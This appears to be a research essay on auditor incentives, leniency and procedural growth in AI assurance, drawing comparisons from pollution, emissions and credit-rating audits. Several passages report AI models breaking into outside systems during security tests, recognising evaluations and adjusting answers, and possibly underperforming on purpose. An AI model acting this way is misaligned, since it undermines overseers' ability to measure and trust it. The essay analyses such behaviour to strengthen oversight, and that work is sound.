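Sellers may have more influence over standards than over laws, because the EU leaves the technical detail to committees that few outsiders follow. For the AI Act, this is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. A committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on Ferrand's certificate. National standards bodies nominate the experts on both committees, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. A large developer or certifier can spare someone for years of meetings much more easily than a charity or a company like Ferrand can.

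BSI, Britain's national standards body, organises British participation in these committees and also sells certification. It keeps the two businesses separate, but the group gains when more companies want certificates. It is hard to establish how many committee members work for certifiers, because national bodies don't routinely publish their experts' names and employers. AI developers, whose interests often conflict with those of certifiers, also send experts.

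The delay in harmonised standards led the EU to postpone the rules, which left notified bodies without their customers for more than a year. BSI complained about this, writing that it was already investing in AI expertise and that uncertainty would discourage such investment. The delay is therefore not clear evidence that certifiers controlled the committees, even though they might benefit from missing standards, since a maker without standards to follow is more likely to need a notified body.

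The first harmonised standard to appear covers how a company organises its work, not how its AI behaves. Certifiers have decades of practice in checking this. But such a standard is also easier to agree on than one that sets how accurate a credit-scoring system must be, so it may have appeared first without anyone's influence.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, mainly on what auditors must know about AI. The general standard already forbids certifiers to consult on systems they certify, and requires them to use a documented method to decide how long each audit should take. The rule on audit length could discourage certifiers from rushing, but it could also protect fees if it stopped a good auditor from finishing early. Neither standard requires certifiers to run the client's software.

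### What accountants and start-ups propose

Accountants have asked for less than the TÜV companies did. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper with the International Federation of Accountants, asks governments to consider what role "voluntary (or mandated)" assessments could play. It recommends defining what each assessment is for, explaining its limits to the public, and aligning standards between countries to reduce costs. It also warns that vague criteria may make it difficult to give any assurance, which a firm trying to sell as much assessment work as possible would be unlikely to point out.

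The paper is less neutral about who should do the work. Six of its seven authors are from EY. Its examples of good practice include the accountants' own assurance standard, ISAE 3000, and code of ethics, and its worked example applies ISAE 3000 to an ISO/IEC 42001 management system. Such details can help decide who gets the work, as the accountants' standard of proof in the Digital Services Act may have done.

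In 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) without waiting for a law. AIUC is a start-up that insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The offering pairs a SOC 2 report on a company's controls with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, which includes technical tests of the agents and a retest every quarter. Quarterly testing brings in more fees than an annual visit, but it also suits products that change every few weeks, and AIUC, as an insurer, has its own reason to want faults found. Records of what the retests find would show whether four a year are worth the fees.

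Desai heads Schellman, an assessment firm whose employee had complained about identical SOC 2 reports. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) discusses the White House accord under which AI developers promised independent assessments. The accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified to do the assessments. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so such rules could exclude some of its cheaper competitors. They would also exclude a firm that designed the controls it was judging. Desai adds that the process must not become so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

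Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) go further in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, arguing that the state's new law requires audits by "a profession that does not exist", and that someone must create one, with accreditation, peer review and a way to hold auditors accountable. They say that accountancy firms have yet to combine knowledge of advanced models with auditing methods, that many specialist evaluators have ties to developers, and that standards bodies don't sign audits. That leaves an opening for a new kind of firm, and according to their author note, they founded one, AIQA Global. Unlike Desai, they don't discuss what the audits should cost. But the gap they describe is real, because the law sets only brief requirements for auditors. The law, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, had already passed when they wrote.

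### Self-interest, expertise or both

Self-interest alone best explains some of this advocacy. TÜV-Verband wanted a notified body for every high-risk system, however simple, and offered no evidence that the makers' own assessments would miss more problems. The same interest shows in marketing, where sellers can evidently present either more or less regulation as a reason to buy. SGS's *EU unveils AI omnibus* (2026) tells customers that the AI Act's complexity makes early action essential, then offers them both advice on closing compliance gaps and independent testing. TÜV SÜD (2025) launched a voluntary certificate of conformity with the act six days after the Commission proposed to postpone the compulsory procedure. DEKRA's *EU Digital and AI Omnibus* presents independent assurance as a service for places "where self-assessment mechanisms increase".

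Expertise better explains requests that only someone who does the work would think to make. BSI noticed that the Omnibus, by deleting references to a few numbered points in an annex, would stop notified bodies from testing data. It also warned that the Commission and notified bodies might duplicate each other's assessments, although a firm interested only in fees could have kept quiet.

In most cases the two motives would lead a firm to ask for the same rules, and nobody outside the firm can separate them. The sellers' requests are more informative than their motives. They mostly ask for compulsory checks to cover more systems and companies, not for longer checks of each one, though there are exceptions, such as the TÜV companies' call for regular renewal. European accountants did the same over sustainability reports. This is weaker evidence of procedural growth than we would expect from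 the theory, but it does show an industry trying to enlarge its market.

### What would show that lobbying changed a rule

A law that matches an industry group's request is weak evidence that the group influenced it. In November 2025, TIC Council, which represents more than a hundred testing, inspection and certification organisations, supported targeted simplification but objected to a proposal that would have let a company declare an Annex III system not to be high-risk without registering it (TIC Council, 2025). The final law kept a simplified duty to register, but Paul, Weiss attribute this to pressure from the EU's data protection authorities, which do not sell certificates.

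BSI's success with data testing is also weaker evidence than it looks. The final law contains the exact list of provisions that BSI asked for, but BSI had taken the list from the original AI Act, so lawmakers may simply have declined to delete it.

Better evidence would be a new provision that only testing bodies had requested, in wording that first appeared in their papers, with drafts or meeting records showing how it reached the text. The rule that lets a platform's financial auditor also perform its Digital Services Act audit is worth investigating because it was absent from the first draft. A researcher could also start from the German register and check whether Germany's negotiating position changed after TÜV-Verband sent its papers in February and March 2026, and whether it changed only on points that no other group had raised.

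Even proof that sellers influenced a rule would not show whether the rule was bad. To check a data-testing rule, a researcher could plant errors in the training data of a few medical devices and count how many of the errors the notified bodies catch.

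## Do auditors of the most advanced AI developers face the same incentives?

A notified body may examine devices from hundreds of manufacturers, so it can risk displeasing one of them. Evaluators of frontier developers have far fewer clients. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, lists five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one of them stopped cooperating, METR would lose a fifth of these partners.

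Few people can audit the most advanced AI developers, and the developers compete to hire them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as arguing that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring, especially as pay at AI companies soared. An evaluator who may later want a job with a developer also has a reason not to offend it.

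Developers also choose which evaluators get access. Until 2028, no American law will require a frontier developer to hire a safety auditor, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator can end the arrangement.

### How access can work like a fee

An evaluator that charges nothing still needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. Suppose it raises $20 million a year from donors, who give because it can report on the newest models. If a quarter of that money depends on its work with one developer, the evaluator risks losing $5 million a year whenever it publishes something that might make the developer withdraw that access. An audit firm runs the same risk when it might upset a client that pays it $5 million a year. Either might soften a conclusion or agree to examine only what the company offers.

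Donors may reward a harsh report, which paying clients rarely do. Well-known evaluators also have some protection against being dropped after a bad review, because the developer would arouse suspicion and have few others to choose from.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Under an earlier policy, according to elizabethbarnes, METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts together made up less than half of its funding. Developers still give METR a lot of free access to their models. If one of them stopped, METR would have to pay for access or do less testing.

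Critics worry more about personal ties. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

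A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That addresses the board seat but not friendships, which can exist before and after an appointment. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. The point about the field's size is stronger, because excluding everyone with such ties might leave few competent examiners. Neither side has shown whether a tie ever changed a finding, so METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its staff's personal ties.

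### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which covers several catastrophic risks from the company's models, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report bases its argument on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide and that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely.

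Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

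Most auditors under the Digital Services Act avoided judging the risks themselves. METR gave its own view of the risk, and readers can tell from its reasons when to stop relying on that view. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, someone has to repeat the assessment for each more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the review's limits. They called it "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

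METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March 2026 that the risk from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. It also found weak reasoning in several places and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

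In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, which assessed the danger of a model automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In the updated version of its review, METR explained that the models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of how well they work alone, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

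A lenient evaluator might also criticise the argument but accept the conclusion, because a developer can tolerate complaints about its reasoning if the overall verdict is favourable. An honest evaluator would do the same if the risks were low. A backcheck by a second evaluator with the same private evidence could show whether the first was lenient or honest.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have punished METR for its criticism. It gave METR much more access in October, whereas X replaced FTI Consulting after a negative audit. But Anthropic is only one developer, and because it had publicly called for outside evaluators, it had more to lose by dropping a critic than a less outspoken company would.

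### Evaluators inside the company

Under the new arrangement, METR's team has access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

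Working inside the company should help evaluators learn what they need to know. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. That is an exaggeration, because auditors can use records to work out whom to ask and about what, but it is a useful warning against judging an audit by the amount of documentation.

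Chiodo also expects embedded auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moore and colleagues called this gradual change of judgement moral seduction, and it can happen even when the company pays the auditor no fee. Evaluators could reduce it by rotating staff and by having colleagues who never visit the company review the conclusions, although rotation is difficult with only six people.

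Redaction has already affected what the public learns. In November, METR published two assessments based on extensive private data. In the first, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. The second, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

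That is a reasonable commercial motive, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of what was missing. But readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to the conclusions, so they have to trust its judgement. METR's independence therefore matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

Preparing for an outside examination can also reveal faults before it begins. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later assembled transcripts to share with METR, noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others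 as serious.

Gathering old records for an outsider exposed a gap in the developer's own search. The episode also shows that adding tests can add risk. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, when a mistake in the set-up connected the models to the internet.

Funding for this kind of work is growing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. By comparison, METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

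Anthropic says independent evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they examine and should not depend on it. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one developer, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits if those businesses trust the models. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

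### Four levels of assurance

An outsider who reads that a frontier developer was audited can't tell whether the auditor spent a week reading documents or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | When developers could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Now, as a minimum for frontier AI |
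| 2 | More about risks across the whole company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | The full range of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Level 1 describes the best of current practice. Most outside assessments don't reach it, because they rely on public information and products. Brundage and colleagues point out that such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. METR's October review was based on a document that Anthropic wrote, and it depended heavily on trusting what the company said. Its November work drew on much more private evidence and came closer to level 2.

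The levels measure confidence in the audit rather than the safety of the model. A developer could undergo a level 2 audit that found serious dangers, and a customer who saw only the number might mistake it for a favorable result. The levels on Common Criteria security certificates had the same problem.

Higher levels also cost more and take longer, which would benefit the testing organisations that employ several of the co-authors, but each level removes something that the reader would otherwise have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate their procedures where possible and focus their effort on the systems that need it most.

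Auditors may find it harder to get enough time than enough money. Developers compete to release models quickly, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' own safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a release date. An outside auditor who needs another month would face the same pressure. If the developer controls the schedule, it can get a shallow audit by allowing too little time, without asking anyone to be lenient.

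### What Illinois will require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The audit rule covers large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

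Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of property damage. Only certain causes count, such as a model giving expert help with building a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must explain which thresholds the developer uses to recognise dangerous abilities, and what the developer does when a model reaches them.

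From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

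The auditor examines compliance and the internal controls that support it, but the act doesn't require the auditor to assess how dangerous the models are. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to adding extra safeguards once a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 55 per cent. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and kept its commitment. That report would be correct even if a model became dangerous at 40 per cent, or if the new model had detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

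The Illinois rule resembles Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it requires only an audit of controls, with no equivalent of the audit of the accounts. Developers also choose their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August report, for example, included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Illinois requires developers to publish and explain any material change within 30 days, which at least lets outsiders object.

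Lawmakers had a good reason to settle for audits of compliance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay by a member of METR's technical staff, argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour only because it learned in training to pass such tests. METR could gain from more demand for audits, so this doubt from one of its staff deserves attention. If Illinois had told auditors to certify the level of risk, many would have refused or filled their reports with disclaimers, as the platforms' auditors did in Europe.

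Few organisations know both auditing standards and frontier models, so the qualifications the act requires could favour either accountants or specialist evaluators. If accountants win most of the work, the audits will probably focus on records and controls. Evaluators would be more likely to run tests, although the act doesn't require them to.

Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue to impose them. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the rule covers, takes in more than $1 million a day. The fine alone will deter few companies from skipping an audit or hiding a report, but the prospect of a public lawsuit over safety might deter more.

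### The White House accord

Six companies promised something similar without a law requiring it. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic says it pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

The accord contained no dates until early December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

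The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company can keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, whatever the contract covers. The accord also doesn't define independence, as the head of the assessment firm Schellman has pointed out, so a company could choose an auditor that sells it other services.

Missing a deadline carries no penalty. The task force that negotiated the deadlines has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. The companies that hire the auditors could then also help decide what the auditors check.

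Six large companies each have less than a month to find an auditor in a field with few qualified people. This makes a thorough choice difficult, and they may turn to firms that can supply staff quickly. Still, it is easier to embarrass a company into keeping a public promise when the promise has a date. In January, journalists can ask each company whom it hired, who pays, and what the auditor may publish.

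### Thin scrutiny now, and what mandates could add

Shallow scrutiny is a more immediate danger for frontier developers than excessive procedure. The weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports, and in METR's October review of one of them, came from too little evidence.

Outsiders can find faults a developer has overlooked. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. These examples don't show how many problems the tests missed.

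An auditor may learn very little from extra tests if a model can recognise them and change its answers. Researchers at the evaluator Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the models adapted to the person. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the questions seemed to come from employees of AI companies. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer revealed this.

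Mandates would weaken auditors' incentive to please developers in one way and strengthen it in another. Once the Illinois rule applies, a developer that dislikes its auditor can replace it but can't do without one, which should make auditors as a group less dependent on developers' goodwill. The rule will also bring new firms into the market. This will relieve the shortage of auditors but make opinion shopping easier, because a developer that receives a harsh report will have more alternatives. A rule about who chooses the auditor could prevent that, as could requiring developers to publish their reasons for every change of auditor.

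Procedural growth also becomes more likely. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on a $5 million audit, so high fees may not restrain padding as they do for a small company like Ferrand. Frontier developers care more about their engineers' time and their release dates than about fees, so they will probably accept another 200 pages from the compliance department more readily than another month of testing. Under a rule that covers only compliance and controls, an auditor can sell them an audit that requires the extra pages but not the extra testing.

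## Would it help to change who chooses and pays the auditor?

A developer that chooses its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. The best evidence on what happens when clients lose that choice comes from Gujarat, India, where economists and the state's pollution regulator changed how factories' auditors were hired, paid and checked.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control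 Board.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements, so auditing in this market was very lenient and involved almost no excess procedure.

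In two industrial regions, the experiment covered all 473 plants that appeared to need this kind of audit. For two years, the researchers and the board changed the rules for about half of these plants, chosen at random.

| | Old system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, later adjusted for accuracy |
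| Who checked the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random fifth of the readings |

The colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year these backchecks also determined the auditors' pay. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Towards the end of that year the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

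Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases. The backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to around 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting better auditors. Higher pay alone is also unlikely to explain it, because the extra 21,000 rupees did not quite cover the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly.

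Plants then polluted 28 per cent less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The worst polluters cleaned up most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was just above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

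Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In a parallel experiment, the board inspected some plants more often, which achieved less than giving the existing auditors a reason to be accurate. According to the researchers' grant report, reposted on Grantome, the extra inspections improved compliance only modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

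### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody can say how much each part of the package mattered, because every plant in the experimental group got all of it. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still invent readings, and one paid more but never checked could do the same. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with backchecks.

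Auditors working under the new rules reported much more pollution once pay for accuracy began, and nothing else in the package changed at that time. Under the old system, auditors also became more accurate after a college had backchecked one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking auditors' work matters, as well as who chooses them.

This uncertainty matters because Gujarat went on to adopt only some of the changes. In 2015 the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees for all such audits. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a set price. But by 2019 the board had still not introduced on-site backchecks, according to 3ie, which funded the study. Board officials read the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions.

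Gujarat therefore kept the rules that stop a plant from shopping for an auditor but dropped the backchecks, which test whether the auditor's measurements are right. A flat fee without backchecks rewards an auditor for skipping the measurements, much as a fixed £20,000 fee rewarded Ferrand's auditor for reading documents for 40 hours instead of 100. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the reform, but neither adopted one.

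### What differs in AI

Pollution auditors measure a physical quantity and compare it with a legal limit, so two competent auditors should get similar numbers. The test that swaps names on résumés is just as easy to repeat. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying them based on how closely they agree would encourage each to guess what the other will say.

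Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all qualified to do the same job. There are few evaluators of frontier models, and their expertise differs. Brundage and colleagues mention, for example, that Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. A developer would also have to show its secrets to whichever organisation it was assigned. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client, and these longer assignments would suit AI developers.

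Accurate reports are also of limited use if nobody acts on them. In the year before the experiment, the board had water or electricity cut off at about a tenth of the plants. New York City's consumer agency, by contrast, overlooked most of the apparent violations of the hiring law.

Hiring software is probably the best place to try the Gujarat reform in AI, because many companies sell similar products and the tests are easy to repeat. A city could assign auditors at random to some vendors, backcheck the auditors of others, do both for a third group and leave the rest alone. This would show which part of the reform matters, but it would need many vendors, since even 473 plants were too few to test the parts separately in Gujarat.

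### Does competition among auditors help?

Governments that want better AI assurance often start by encouraging more firms to offer it. But garages that test car emissions became more lenient when they had more competitors.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other private test stations in New York State. Garages with more rivals nearby passed more of the cars they tested, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Leniency rose with each additional rival, up to about the sixth. Newly opened garages were the most lenient, presumably because they had the fewest regular customers.

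Bennett and colleagues found that differences between vehicles, such as cleaner cars in more competitive areas, were very unlikely to explain the result. The effect was also stronger for cars built before 1996, whose results are easier to falsify because a mechanic measures the exhaust and can test a cleaner car instead. In newer cars, an on-board computer records faults. AI auditors might similarly find it harder to skew the result of an automated test than a written judgement.

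Test prices were restricted, so the garages could not compete on price and instead competed by giving customers the passes they wanted. This suggests that fixed fees don't prevent leniency if the client still chooses the examiner, and that random assignment may have been essential in Gujarat.

Competition may have had a similar effect on credit ratings, which borrowers usually pay for. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the market, but a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing under a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study this effect.

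Where Fitch gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had expanded in industries where default was hard to predict anyway. They found that predictions based on companies' accounts worked just as well where Fitch was strong. They also found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. One explanation they offer is that competition reduces an agency's expected future profits, so it has less to lose by damaging its reputation. But the result isn't settled. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined it against the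 opposing view that agencies would not sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

Competition may do less harm when firms specialise. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by finding a niche. AI evaluators have begun to specialise, but a developer that needs only one auditor's signature to satisfy a law will treat them as substitutes.

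Competition limits padding, because a client can refuse to pay for unnecessary work if another auditor will do less. But it can also push fees too low to pay for necessary work, as in Gujarat's old system, where fees didn't cover the measurements. Competition therefore tends to reduce procedural growth and increase leniency, unless auditors compete for something other than the client's approval, as they did in the experiment's second year, when they competed for an accuracy bonus.

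### Compulsory rotation

A rotation rule makes a company change its auditor after a set number of years. In theory this makes auditors stricter, because they have less future business to lose. Ferrand's auditor earned £5,250 less by testing the software than by reading documents, because a serious finding might cost it £30,000 in later profit. Suppose it must leave after three annual audits that each earn it £8,000 in profit. In its first year it has at most £16,000 of later profit to lose, so testing would reduce its earnings by £2,800 instead. In its last year testing would not reduce its earnings from Ferrand at all, although the auditor may still want other clients to see it as easy-going.

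The available evidence on compulsory rotation is less encouraging. Gujarat already barred audit firms from staying with a plant for more than three years in a row, yet auditors under the old system still reported 29 per cent of readings falsely. False reporting might have been even worse without the limit, but the limit clearly wasn't enough. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended compulsory rotation when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out. American law instead requires the partner in charge to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay.

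If the client chooses the next auditor, rotation also gives it regular chances to seek a milder opinion without arousing suspicion. When X replaced FTI Consulting after a harsh report, outsiders could at least see that it had kept its auditor for only one round. Under a three-year limit, such a change would often look routine.

Rotation probably also adds procedure, because each new auditor has to learn how the client's systems work and the client has to explain them again. Some of this repetition is useful, since a new auditor may notice what the previous one missed. The loss of knowledge would be more serious for frontier developers, whose systems few evaluators understand. Overall, rotation may reduce leniency a little, but it does not limit procedural growth.

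### Bans on selling advice to audit clients

The consulting fees Enron paid its auditor made the case for such bans famous, but New York's garages show the mechanism more clearly. Most businesses that test emissions there also repair cars. According to Bennett and colleagues, a garage earns little from a test, while a loyal customer can bring it repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. They found that garages tended to be lenient, even though a garage could also profit by failing sound cars and charging for repairs. Banning testers from doing repairs would remove the reward for leniency, though the study didn't test such a ban.

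Li and colleagues found that ESG raters favoured their new owners' credit clients, which suggests the same. So banning auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit should reduce leniency wherever other sales are worth more than the audit. It should also slow the growth of procedures, because auditors could no longer earn money from both advising on and auditing each new requirement.

But under a ban, the client still chooses the auditor and pays the audit fee. European auditors of online platforms work under a similar ban, yet most of them were lenient on the broadest duties and kept asking for more documents. A ban seems worth having for AI even though a separate adviser costs the client more, but it can't replace random assignment or backchecks.

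### Who else could pay for AI audits?

Developers and philanthropists pay for most frontier AI evaluation today. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, but they say there is little evidence on how well these work and don't yet recommend any of them. The judgements in this table therefore rest mostly on the incentives each payer would have.

| Who pays | Effect on leniency | Effect on procedural growth |
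|---|---|---|
| All developers, through a levy | Reduces it if an independent body picks the auditors | Reduces it only if the levy has a ceiling |
| A regulator, from a pool | Reduces it if the regulator also picks the auditors | Reduces it under a fixed budget, but not if the pool reimburses costs |
| Insurers | Reduces it for losses they cover | Uncertain |
| Customers | Reduces it if faults would cost them money | May increase it through repeated audits |
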